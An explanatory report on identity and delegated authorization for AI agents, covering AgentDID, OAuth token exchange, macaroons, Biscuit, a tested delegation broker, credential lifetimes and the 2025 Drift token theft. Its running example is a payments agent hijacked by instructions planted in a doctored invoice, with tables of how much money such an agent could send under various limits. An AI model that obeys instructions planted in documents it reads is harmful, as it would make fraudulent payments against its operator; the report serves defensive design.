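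Portability makes revocation harder, because a planner that does not contact the firm will not learn that the firm withdrew the credential this morning. Kalyanasundaram suggests that issuers publish a status record for verifiers to check, but considers prompt revocation an open problem. Without that check, verifiers can keep accepting a withdrawn credential until it expires.

### The AgentDID tests

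AgentDID is a working prototype of this approach. Each agent has an identifier on a blockchain and two key pairs. The agent uses an operational key for everyday signing, while its controller keeps an administrative key that can replace the operational one. If someone steals the operational key, the controller can replace it in the public record without having every credential reissued. However, the prototype caches records to save time, so a verifier might accept the stolen key until it refreshes its copy.

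To authenticate, one agent sends the other a random value. The other signs it together with its credentials, and the first agent looks up the keys and checks the signatures, issuers and expiry dates. The first agent then sets a small task, such as summarising a text, getting the date and computing a hash with a tool, to see whether the other is working. Finally, the two compare hashes of their conversation so far, in case one has lost part of it.

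Xu and colleagues ran the prototype on one 24-core machine, with two Qwen language models reached over the internet and a public test version of the Ethereum blockchain. They registered 100 identifiers one after another. Registration took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 at the previous year's average prices. They then had between 1 and 50 pairs of agents authenticate at the same time:

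| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking identity | About 6.5 seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain |
| Test task | About the same, mostly waiting for the language model |
| Comparing conversations | Under 1 second |
| Whole procedure | About 13.5 seconds, at every number of pairs |
| Completed procedures, 1 pair | 0.07 a second |
| Completed procedures, 50 pairs | 3.25 a second |

The steady 13.5 seconds is encouraging because it shows that 50 pairs did not slow one another down much. But the rise in throughput mostly follows from that steady time, since throughput is roughly the number of pairs divided by 13.5 seconds. The test did not reach the load at which performance starts to degrade, and 100 agents is far from the millions discussed in the paper. It also did not compare the system with a central server, so the results do not support the paper's concern that central authentication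 becomes a bottleneck.

The delays matter more here. An agent that runs for three seconds would finish long before its registration did, so it would have to use its parent's identity or one prepared earlier. An agent making 10 calls a second cannot take 13.5 seconds to authenticate each one, so the two agents would authenticate once and reuse the result, which becomes another stored decision. Much of the delay comes from the blockchain and the test task, and a design that published its keys on an ordinary web server should be considerably faster.

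### Do existing standards suffice?

NIST has made the case for building on what companies already use, and Kasselman and colleagues make a similar one for the internet's standards. Their argument runs:

1. The failures that agents cause today, such as shared logins, permanent API keys and excessive permissions, are old failures of identity management.
2. Existing standards already address them. SPIFFE identifies programs, OAuth limits what they may do, and DPoP ties tokens to keys.
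3. New protocols invented in isolation repeat old work and do not interoperate.
4. Organisations should therefore extend the existing standards, and invent something only where those fall short.

This argument is persuasive when one company controls both the agent and the service it calls. In that setting, the planner and the payments agent need only the certificates and tokens described above. The second premise is weaker for agents from outside the company. NIST acknowledges that businesses have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may struggle to distinguish it from a human. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's initial effort.

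The case for portable credentials starts at that edge:

1. A verifier can rely on a credential only if it trusts the issuer.
2. Organisations have no issuer in common, and arranging trust between each pair does not scale. Among 100 firms there are 4,950 pairs.
3. Agents will often work briefly with agents from firms they have never dealt with.
4. Agents therefore need to carry proof that a stranger can check.

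Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, takes this further in a comment on NIST's August post. It argues that anyone who relies on an agent also relies on the machines, staff and key management of the agent's home organisation, and that these dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations combine. Hushmesh concludes that verifiers need evidence about each dependency, and that extending current identity systems won't supply it.

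The case for decentralised identifiers depends mostly on the premise that agents will deal with strangers, which is a forecast. Two firms that already have a contract can exchange the public keys of their certificate authorities, which SPIFFE supports. Decentralised identifiers make it easy to find an issuer's key, but somebody still has to decide which issuers to trust, and Kalyanasundaram regards how to run lists of accepted issuers as unsettled.

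Kalyanasundaram takes a position between the two, arguing that companies should extend OAuth and related standards internally, and that agents should carry verifiable credentials when they cross to an organisation with no shared identity provider. This seems the most sensible division, though revocation gets slower where a company has least control over the agent. Services should query the issuer directly where they can. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* describes Finland's Suomi.fi service, which lets online services check in real time whether one person may act for another. A verifier that uses such a service can learn that permission has been withdrawn the next time it queries.

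### Where the standards work stands

NIST's project has broadened since the February concept paper and now covers consumer as well as enterprise uses. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, one of the project's leaders, described about 650 emailed responses and a community divided over whether to adapt current standards or replace them, with more people favoring adaptation.

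In October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets: each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. What an agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet, which narrows its disagreement with the advocates of new designs. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples from NIST's laboratory, and the project is still taking comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

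The Internet Engineering Task Force's WIMSE group, which works on workload identity across multiple systems, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. By September 9, the group's version had replaced theirs. The new version is still a draft, so companies that build on it now should expect changes.

### What authentication cannot show

A payments agent hijacked by the doctored invoice is a confused deputy. It still holds its own key, so it passes mutual TLS and DPoP. It also passes attestation, and SPIRE renews its certificate, because its program file has not changed and it runs on the same machine under the same account.

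AgentDID's extra checks come closest to examining the agent itself, but they would not detect the hijacking. A hijacked agent can summarise a text and compute a hash as well as an honest one. Comparing the two agents' conversation records would also miss the planted instruction, because it came from a file that only one of them read. Xu and colleagues designed these checks to detect agents that misstate their condition or have lost their context.

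*New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, distinguishes identity systems, which establish who is acting, from trustworthiness, which determines whether that actor is reliable. The agency's expert group plans benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, since an agent that was reliable when it received its certificate may not be an hour later. A company has to detect a hijack from what the agent does, such as making payments to accounts the company has never used. Authentication can then identify which running copy made those payments, so the company knows which credentials to revoke.

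## Passing authority from one agent to another

Even after the payments agent has proved which running copy it is, the payment service must still check what the finance manager allowed the agent to do. The manager gave that authority to the planner, so the planner has to pass some of it on. The simplest way is for the planner to give the payments agent a copy of its own token to present. The company then can't stop one agent without stopping the other, which is the same problem as when two copies share one key. Kalyanasundaram describes a similar shortcut, in which an agent works inside the session of the user who launched it. Every log entry then names the user, and the agent has all of the user's permissions even if its task needs only one.

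Alternatively, the authorization server can issue a separate token to the payments agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a standard way to request one and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An impersonation token identifies its holder as the manager, so the payment service treats the agent as the manager. A delegation token names both the manager and the payments agent and shows that the agent is acting for the manager.

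| Method | Whom the payment service sees | Can the authority be narrower? | Can the company stop only the payments agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | The planner | No | No |
| Impersonation | The manager | Yes | Only if the issuer recorded which agent received the token |
| Delegation | The manager and the payments agent | Yes | Yes, because verifiers can refuse tokens that name it as the actor |

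### Token exchange, field by field

In the earlier payment example, the payments agent traded the planner's token for one that worked at the payment service. If the company wants the new token to record the delegation, the agent's request contains these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Grant type | Token exchange | The kind of request |
| Subject token | The planner's access token | The agent wants to act for the manager, who is this token's subject |
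| Subject token type | Access token | How to read the subject token |
| Actor token | A signed token that identifies the payments agent | Who will use the new token |
| Actor token type | JSON Web Token | How to read the actor token |
| Resource | The payment service's address | Where the agent will use the new token |
| Scope | Create payments | What the agent wants to do there |

The actor token is optional, but a request without one can only produce an impersonation token. The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. The planner's token can carry a "may act" claim, which names the payments agent as a party that may act for the manager. If the search agent obtained the planner's token and tried to exchange it, the server could refuse because the names wouldn't match. This works only if the server authenticates whoever makes the request. Jones and colleagues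 warn that a server that skips this check lets anyone with a stolen token exchange it for others.

The server replies with the new token and its lifetime, usually without a refresh token. The new token's subject is still the manager. An "actor" claim names the payments agent, and a second actor claim nested inside it can name the planner. If the payments agent passed the work on again, the next agent would become the current actor and the payments agent would move one level deeper.

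Investigators can trace the whole delegation chain from the nested names, but the standard requires a verifier to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If the company discovers that someone has hijacked the planner, the payment service can read the planner's name in the payments agent's token, but the standard doesn't let it refuse the payment for that reason. Instead, the authorization server has to refuse further exchanges and revoke the tokens it has already issued.

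Token exchange also doesn't guarantee attenuation. Jones and colleagues suggest using scope to limit abuse, but leave the policy to whoever runs the server. An agent can easily request more authority than it needs. Suppose the payments agent needs to read the supplier register and create payments, so it asks for "read" and "create" at both the register and the payment service. Every scope applies at every service, so the token also lets it create suppliers. A hijacked agent could then register the attacker's account as a supplier and pay it. Requesting a separate token for each service, with only the scope needed there, would avoid the problem.

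The new token can also outlive the old one. In the standard's example of delegation, the new token expires 59 minutes later than the old one. A company that wants each exchange to limit the duration of authority as well as its scope therefore has to configure its server to cap the new token at the old token's remaining lifetime. The standard also treats the exchange as a one-time event, so revoking the old token invalidates the new one only if the implementation links them.

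### Tokens for one tool server

The resource field matters most when an agent uses tools that strangers run. Suppose the planner calls a currency converter on an MCP server that turns out to be malicious. If the planner's token worked everywhere, the converter could replay it at the payment service. The Model Context Protocol requires the agent's side to name the intended tool server in this field, both when it asks for authorization and when it collects the token. This lets each tool server reject tokens meant for another. The security notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) point out that the protection depends on the authorization server supporting the field. The agent must send the field even if the server doesn't support it.

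Audience restriction limits where a token works, but an agent's permissions at one server tend to grow over time. If a token lacks a permission, the tool server replies with the scopes the call needs. The agent's client then requests a new token with those scopes and all the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps permissions it still needs. An agent that reads invoices in the morning and pays one in the afternoon can therefore end the day with a token that allows both. This is the opposite of attenuation, though the authorization server can still refuse the larger request.

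*Delegation Without Trust* cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which more than 40% exposed tools with no authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Narrowing a token without the issuer

In token exchange, the issuer has to create every narrower token, but some token formats let the holder add limits without contacting anyone. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes one such format. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of limits called caveats, and a short string called a tag, which protects the rest from tampering.

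The tag comes from a function called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and produces a short, random-looking output. Anyone with the key can recompute the output, but nobody can work back from the output to the key. The payment service keeps a secret root key K and starts a macaroon by computing a tag from its identifier. Each time a holder adds a caveat, the old tag becomes the key for computing the new one:

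```
t0 = HMAC(K,  "grant 731")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "amount at most 5,000 euros")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "payee is supplier 118")
```

Suppose the payment service gives the planner the macaroon with tag t0, which allows any payment. The planner adds the amount limit, computes t1, and gives the payments agent the macaroon with t1 in place of t0. The payments agent starts a helper agent to pay one invoice. For the helper, the payments agent adds the payee limit, computes t2, and passes on the macaroon with t2 in place of t1.

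| Holder | Caveats in its macaroon | Tag | What it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | None | t0 | Anything |
| Payments agent | Amount | t1 | Any payee, up to €5,000 a payment |
| Helper | Amount, payee | t2 | Supplier 118, up to €5,000 a payment |

When the helper asks to pay €4,200 to supplier 118, the payment service uses the identifier to look up K and recomputes t0, t1 and t2 in order. The final tag matches the one in the macaroon, and the payment satisfies both caveats, so the service accepts the request.

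Suppose a hijacked helper deletes the payee limit. The payment service will then compute t1 and compare it with the tag. The helper has only t2, and to find t1 it would have to recover an HMAC key from the HMAC's output. If the helper changes 5,000 to 50,000, every later tag changes and the check also fails. The helper can use t2 as the next key to add a caveat of "at most 50,000 euros", but the payment has to satisfy every caveat, so the limit of 5,000 still applies.

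This protects the system from the agents that receive authority, but not from the ones that gave it. The payments agent still has t1, so an attacker who takes over that agent can pay any supplier, whatever limits the agent put on the helper. The scheme also depends on verifiers rejecting tokens with caveats they don't understand. If the payment service skipped an unfamiliar limit, the agent that added it would wrongly believe it had narrowed the token. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), an individual proposal for agent permissions, explicitly requires verifiers to reject a permission that contains an unfamiliar constraint unless the issuer marked that constraint as optional.

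Macaroons are fast. In Birgisson and colleagues' tests, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while an RSA signature, a common public-key method, took 458. Their main disadvantage is that only the service with the root key can verify them, because anyone who holds that key can also create or alter them. In a talk, Madden (2024) notes that macaroons can carry OAuth limits such as scope, audience and expiry as caveats, but gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

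Biscuit, a token format that is now a project of the Eclipse Foundation, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can verify a token. It works as follows:

1. The issuer generates a fresh key pair. It signs the first block of the token, which states the basic rights, together with the fresh public key. The token also carries the matching private key.
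2. To add a limit, the holder generates another key pair. It uses the private key in the token to sign a new block and the new public key.
3. The holder puts the new private key in the token in place of the old one and passes the token on.

A recipient can't remove the last block of a Biscuit token without the private key that signed it, which the previous holder deleted from the token. A recipient can still add a block that claims extra rights, but by default the verifier's own rules count only rights from the first block. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can add further blocks, but an agent can still pass the sealed token to another agent unchanged because Biscuit is a bearer format. To prevent this, both formats would need a limit that requires proof of possession.

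### What each method costs when access is withdrawn

If agents contact the issuer for every delegation, each one takes a round trip, and nobody can delegate while the issuer is down. The issuer can also apply the company's current policy each time and keep a record of who received what. Agents that narrow tokens themselves avoid the delay and can work through an outage, but the issuer doesn't know which tokens exist. The documentation for a Biscuit library lists revocation as a non-goal, because it requires keeping state outside the token. The difference shows when the company discovers that the planner is compromised:

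| What the company wants | Issuer contacted for each delegation | Tokens narrowed offline |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the planner from delegating again | The issuer refuses its next request | The planner can go on creating tokens, which fail only at verifiers that know about the revocation |
| Find every agent with authority from the planner | The issuer can consult its records | Nobody has a list unless the agents report what they do |
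| Cut off all of those agents | The issuer has to revoke each token, unless the company has linked them | One entry at each verifier covers them all |
| Make derived tokens expire with the planner's | The issuer has to set the expiry correctly | A derived token can't outlive its parent |

Token exchange can thus give the company a list of derived tokens without a built-in link between them, while an offline token contains the link but leaves the company without a list. In Biscuit, each block's signature also serves as a revocation identifier and appears in every token derived from that block. If the payment service rejects the signature on the planner's block, it also rejects the tokens held by the payments agent and the helper, even if nobody knew the helper existed. With macaroons, the payment service can delete the root key for grant 731, which invalidates every macaroon derived from that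 key.

The payment service still has to receive the revocation. UCAN, another format for offline delegation, is designed to keep working when parts of the network can't reach one another. An agent that delegated authority can withdraw it by signing a revocation message, but a verifier keeps accepting the token until the message arrives or the token expires. A caveat that another service has to confirm, described by Birgisson and colleagues, can shorten this exposure window. The planner's macaroon could require a fresh confirmation from the company's revocation service, valid for a few seconds. But the helper would then have to contact that service before paying, so the delegation would no longer be fully offline.

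For the payments agent, contacting the issuer seems clearly worth the delay, since a round trip is short compared with the time a language model takes to respond. Offline narrowing suits the search agents that run for three seconds and can only read files. If their tokens expire within a minute, the company probably doesn't need to revoke them individually.

### A broker tested against hijacked agents

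*Delegation Without Trust* combines these methods and tests the result. Its authors, Dantuluri and Sundi, work at VotalAI, a company that sells a security product for agents called LLM Shield. They start from four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that seeks extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. From these they derive eight requirements, and they rate nine existing standards and formats against them:

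| Requirement | Rated as meeting it directly |
|---|---|
| Every delegation traces back to a human's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A stolen token fails away from the program it belongs to | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials have short lifetimes | OAuth, OpenID Connect (a sign-in layer on top of OAuth), token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
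| Software replaces keys and secrets automatically | SPIFFE |
| Revocation reaches verifiers promptly | None |
| A tamper-evident log ties each action to its delegation chain | None |
| Something other than the model decides what to allow | OAuth, macaroons, Biscuit |

None of the nine meets every requirement, and none fully provides prompt revocation. Dantuluri and Sundi made their ratings by reading the specifications, and they invite readers to check them. The ratings do need some checking, because they rate MCP as partly covering key replacement and revocation in one table but list both as outside MCP's scope in another.

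They also surveyed four popular ways of building agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a language model and checked whether its forbidden tool calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they only read the authorization specification. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default, and all four attacks worked against them. MCP fully met the requirement for short lifetimes and partly met some others, but it was only partly protected against stolen tokens and remained open to the other three attacks.

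The LangGraph result is the strongest of these because it comes from running the software. The findings for the other frameworks depend on Dantuluri and Sundi having read the code or specification correctly. They report that a separate audit reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits, none of which rechecked each call against its actual arguments by default. None of the three frameworks in the survey claims to be an authorization system, so the survey shows what developers have to add themselves, not that the software is faulty.

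One proposed solution is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. For each delegation, it issues a new short-lived token that is narrower in scope than the last and tied to the receiving agent's workload identity. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, limits and revocation status before allowing the call. Revoking a token also revokes all tokens derived from it.

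Dantuluri and Sundi compared the broker with a default setup in which every agent holds the same broad bearer token and the model decides what is permitted:

| Test | Default setup | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Four attacks | All succeeded | All blocked |
| Eleven attacks on the broker's own design | Not applicable | All blocked |
| 200,000 random or altered tokens | Not applicable | None accepted |
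| Actions open to a compromised sub-agent, out of 8,100, in 2,000 random scenarios | 8,100 every time | 1.5 on average |

The last row is the paper's most useful result, though less surprising than it looks. The sub-agents could reach 1.5 actions on average because the scenarios delegated that many. The test shows that the broker enforced the limits it received. Dantuluri and Sundi emphasise that reach under the broker depends on the task, not on the size of the system. If the company added 10,000 tools, a hijacked sub-agent would still reach only what its task allowed, whereas with a shared token it could reach all of them.

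The 200,000 rejected tokens are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody would expect a random guess to match a long HMAC tag. The test would catch a careless programming error but probably not a subtle design flaw. The 11 deliberate attacks, which include using a token derived from a revoked one, are more informative. However, the paper doesn't measure how long a revocation takes to have effect. Checking for revocation is simple when one broker handles every call, but a company with many brokers would have to notify all of them.

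The study is also limited because scripted agents issued the calls, so the tests don't show whether a live model could finish useful work under such narrow permissions. The 8,100 actions were combinations of tools and resources in a synthetic environment, and a real system would have to translate each tool call into that form correctly. The broker doesn't stop a thief who has both the token and the victim's workload identity. VotalAI has a commercial interest in the result. It hasn't released the broker's code, so other researchers would have to rebuild it to repeat the tests.

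### When the harmful act is within scope

A confused deputy can still do harm within its grant, however much attenuation has narrowed it. Dantuluri and Sundi list the confused deputy among the attacks their broker blocked, but the blocked call was presumably outside the grant, since the broker allows any call inside it. They measure reach by counting pairs of a tool and a resource, so a sub-agent permitted to pay supplier 118 counts as having one reachable action whether it pays €4,200 or €42,000.

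Narrower grants do turn more harmful acts into forbidden ones. Take the doctored invoice again, and suppose that the payment service has no limits of its own. The payments agent can make 3,000 calls before its token expires:

| What the token allows | Is the false payment accepted? | Most that a hijacked agent could send in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | Yes | No limit in the token |
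| Up to €5,000 a payment, to anyone | Yes | €15 million, to any account |
| Up to €5,000 a payment, to registered suppliers | No | €15 million, to real suppliers |
| €4,200 to this supplier's registered account | No | €12.6 million, by repeating one correct payment |
| The same payment, once only | No | €4,200, to the right supplier |

The jump between the last two rows shows a weakness of limits written into a token. "At most 5,000 euros" is a condition on one request, which the payment service can check from that request alone. To enforce a limit on the number of payments or their total, the service has to keep a record of the payments it has already accepted. If the planner gives five agents a weekly limit of €50,000 each, they can spend €250,000 a week between them unless the service adds up their payments. Kroehl recognises this problem for rate limits and requires a verifier that can't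 keep count to reject any permission with a mandatory rate limit.

A limit on the payee also needs a trustworthy source for the account number. *Delegation Without Trust* describes two systems that help with this. PAuth derives permissions from the user's own request, so a service can check that a value came from a legitimate step and not from injected text. CaMeL takes the plan from the user's request, holds the agent to it, and tracks where each piece of data came from. Either system gives the company a better chance of catching an account number taken from the invoice instead of the supplier register.

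Both work best when the user's request settles most of what should happen. If the user asks an agent to pay everything due this week, the agent has to decide which invoices are due, and a doctored due date can lead it to pay a real supplier too early. Kroehl's proposal lets the issuer mark some actions as "hold", so that they wait for a decision even when they meet every other condition. The company could hold unusually large or early payments, but the rest would still go through on the agent's judgement, including any that an attacker had influenced.

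## How long a credential should last

The payments agent's token lasts five minutes and its certificate lasts an hour. These lifetimes determine how long a thief can use a stolen token if nobody tells the payment service to reject it.

A credential's lifetime is different from the length of a session, which is the time an agent can keep working under one approval. If a manager approves payments for an eight-hour day, the agent will go through 96 five-minute tokens in one session, using a refresh token to get each new one. Key rotation is also separate. It replaces the key that the authorization server uses to sign tokens, and the server may use the same key for months.

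A short lifetime therefore doesn't guarantee that access ends soon, since a thief may hold the refresh token as well.

### Expiry as a revocation without a message

If the manager withdraws approval at 10:01:00, the payment service stops accepting the payments agent's token when it expires at 10:05:00, and the authorization server refuses to issue the agent another. Nobody has to notify the payment service, so this works even if the network between it and the authorization server has failed. But if the payment service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the service accepts the token for 30 seconds too long.

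*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests this method with tokens that last about five minutes, and acknowledges that refreshing them adds delay.

The company also has to wait for the expiry. Let *v* be the number of calls per second, *L* the lifetime in seconds, and *r* the number of seconds between the token's issue and its revocation. Then:

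```
calls after revocation = v × (L − r)
worst case (r = 0)     = v × L
```

If a revoked token still works until it expires, it can be used after revocation for at most the request rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calls this product "velocity vulnerability". With a 60-second token, a person who makes one request a second can make up to 60 requests, while software that makes 10,000 a second can make up to 600,000. If the revocation falls at a random moment in the token's life, the average number of requests after revocation is half the maximum.

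A shorter lifetime also means more work for the issuer. The table assumes 10 calls a second for each agent, and 10,000 agents that each renew one credential when it expires:

| Lifetime | Most calls after revocation | Average | Renewals the issuer handles | Issuer outage that stops every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 864,000 | 432,000 | 0.1 a second | 24 hours |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 18,000 | 3 a second | 1 hour |
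| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 1,500 | 33 a second | 5 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 300 | 150 | 333 a second | 30 seconds |

The speed in the formula is the speed of whoever holds the credential. A thief with a bearer token could send 1,000 calls a second from several machines, or 300,000 in five minutes. The formula gives a firm limit only if the payment service caps the rate.

Agents that wait until the last second to renew will stop if the issuer is unavailable at that moment, so they should renew early. If they renew halfway through the lifetime, they can keep working through any outage of up to half a lifetime. But the issuer then handles twice as many renewals, and a revoked credential has between half and all of its lifetime left. For a five-minute token, renewing halfway raises the average number of calls after revocation from 1,500 to 2,250, while the worst case stays at 3,000.

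During a longer outage, the operators can let the agents stop or let verifiers accept expired credentials for a while. The second choice keeps the agents running, but it adds the extra time to *L* and gives an attacker a reason to take the issuer offline.

Credentials commonly last about an hour by default. An older edition of SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists defaults of one hour for a program's credential and 24 hours for the key the server uses to sign credentials. In 2025 the default was also an hour for temporary role credentials at Amazon Web Services and access tokens at Google Cloud, and it varied between 60 and 90 minutes for access tokens from Microsoft's Entra ID. At 10 calls a second, a company that keeps a one-hour default accepts up to 36,000 calls after revoking a credential.

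### The Drift token theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation of what happened when someone stole those tokens. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of hundreds of victims, published its own timeline. The entry for March to June comes from Salesloft's findings, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*.

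| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service. They later took customers' OAuth tokens from Drift's cloud environment |
| August 8 | Earliest known misuse of the tokens at Salesforce |
| August 9 | The attackers used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes |
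| August 12 | First login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| August 17 | The attackers copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds |
| August 18 | Misuse at Salesforce continued until at least this date |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare |
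| August 28 | Google confirmed the theft of the Drift Email tokens, which it then revoked |

The Salesforce tokens were open to misuse for 12 days, from August 8 to August 20. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft said in a notice on August 20 that it had detected the problem that day. The tokens were therefore probably revoked less than a day after detection, and nearly all of the 12 days passed before it. The August 20 revocation didn't cover Drift Email, whose tokens Google revoked about 19 days after their first known misuse.

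*UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the thieves had refresh tokens as well as access tokens. Shorter-lived access tokens would therefore have changed little, because the thieves could have kept renewing them. If they had held only a five-minute access token, they would have lost access to Cloudflare's records on August 12, five days before the main theft. But copying the support cases took less than five minutes, so a thief who knew what to look for could have done it with one fresh token.

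Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its third-party services every week. The thieves spent about four and a half days in its Salesforce account, so a weekly replacement would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of interrupting them. But if they still had access to Drift's systems, they could have taken the new secret too. Cloudflare also recommends tying third-party sessions to particular connections and addresses, which would have made the copied tokens much harder to use elsewhere.

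Some of the stolen support cases contained other credentials, and revoking Drift's tokens did not disable them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

### Limiting the number of uses

An issuer can also limit a credential by the number of calls. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, argue that expiry by the clock suits fast agents poorly. They propose limits on how many times an agent may use a credential. Parakhin shows what such a limit guarantees:

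1. The issuer creates a credential that is good for *n* calls.
2. When the company revokes the agent's access, the agent has already made *k* of those calls.
3. It can make at most *n* − *k* more calls before it has to ask the issuer for a new credential.
4. The issuer refuses.

The agent therefore makes at most *n* further calls, however fast it works. If *n* is 50, the payments agent can make 50 calls after revocation, compared with 3,000 under a five-minute token. The bound held in every run of Parakhin's simulation.

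The agent renews once every *n* calls, so the overhead is 1/*n*, which is 2% for 50 calls and 10% for 10. At 10 calls a second, a limit of 50 means a renewal every five seconds, which is as much work for the issuer as a five-second lifetime. A call limit saves work when agents are often idle, since they renew only after using up their calls. But an agent that makes one call a day could keep a 50-call credential for seven weeks. The issuer should therefore also set an expiry time, which limits further calls to the smaller of *n* and *v* × *L*.

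This guarantee depends on a reliable count, and several ordinary arrangements weaken it:

| Arrangement, with a limit of 50 | Most calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| One payment service keeps the count | 50 |
| Four copies of the payment service count separately | 200 |
| Five payments agents have 50 calls each | 250 |
| Five such agents, and four copies that count separately | 1,000 |
| The agent keeps its own count | No limit |

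**Who keeps the count.** The verifier or the issuer has to count a token's uses, because an agent that an attacker controls can ignore its own count, and a thief can copy the token before the agent has used it. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, a token can carry a budget of 50 cents, but the verifier doesn't add up what the agent spends. The software that runs the agent has to do that.

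The issuer also has to keep a record of what it has already approved. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from three model families on 282 risky actions, such as payments, and left the outcome of each run unclear, for example by withholding the confirmation. The agents asked to repeat the action in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58% of those where the confirmation was missing. An issuer that tracked only single-use tokens gave out a new one for every repeat request, so a single approval could lead to two payments. When the issuer kept a permanent record of each approval and its remaining uses, it refused every repeat.

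The 39.8% comes from runs designed to leave agents unsure, so ordinary work would presumably produce fewer repeats. The fix takes little time, averaging 0.92 milliseconds per action. It prevents double payments only if the payment service also uses request identifiers to detect repeats, because the agent may resend a payment that has already gone through.

When several copies of a service check the same credential, they can share one count of its uses only while they can reach one another. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable. Suppose a credential allows one more payment, and two copies of the payment service lose contact. If only one copy receives a request, it should approve it. If both receive one, neither has information about the other's request, so both approve and the agent makes two payments.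 The operators must either let a copy refuse a valid payment or accept that the agent may exceed the limit.

They can avoid this choice by dividing the uses in advance. With 50 calls and four copies, two copies get 13 and two get 12. The total can never exceed 50, but an agent whose calls all reach one copy may have to stop after 12. Two copies must be in contact to move unused calls between them.

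Zhu and Wang also describe a failure caused by a missing reply. The planner has permission for two payments and gives one to each of two agents. The second agent pays. The first agent sends its payment but receives no reply, so the planner assumes the payment failed and gives that permission to the second agent, which pays again. Then the first payment goes through, making three payments. To prevent this, the system has to treat the permission as used until the payment service confirms that the payment didn't happen and can't happen later.

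Parakhin's bound applies to each credential, so when several agents hold their own credentials, their allowances add up. If a hijacked planner can start new agents, the total grows until the issuer refuses it more credentials. A better design counts each agent's calls against the planner's own allowance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a version of this for two purchasing agents that share one limit. Before each purchase, the system reserves part of that limit so that the other agent can't use it.

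The bound limits the number of calls but not the harm in each, so Parakhin leaves the harm from the worst *n* actions as an open problem. Under a limit of 50 calls, payments of €5,000 each could still total €250,000. Cloudflare's timeline lists fewer than 30 actions by the thieves, who took the data in a single bulk job, so the same limit might not have stopped them.

Budgets that measure harm work better here. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes separate ceilings on irreversible effects, the total damage an agent could do, the sensitivity of the data it touches, and other quantities. Zhu and Wang let a budget combine amounts such as euros and calls, but the payment service has to know the most an action could use before accepting it. That maximum is easy to determine for a payment but much harder for a database query, which could return one record or all of them.

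### Do short lifetimes make revocation unnecessary?

Some designers see short lifetimes as a replacement for revocation. Their argument runs:

1. Every credential expires soon after its issue.
2. Once the company decides to stop an agent, the issuer refuses to renew its credentials.
3. When a credential expires, everything that depended on it stops.
4. The company can tolerate whatever an attacker does in one lifetime.
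5. The company therefore doesn't need a separate way to revoke credentials.

Companies often leave some credentials long-lived, such as Drift's refresh tokens and API keys in configuration files. Constantly reissuing credentials is also a poor fit for agents that run for weeks, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes about decentralised identity systems. A long task can fail at each renewal.

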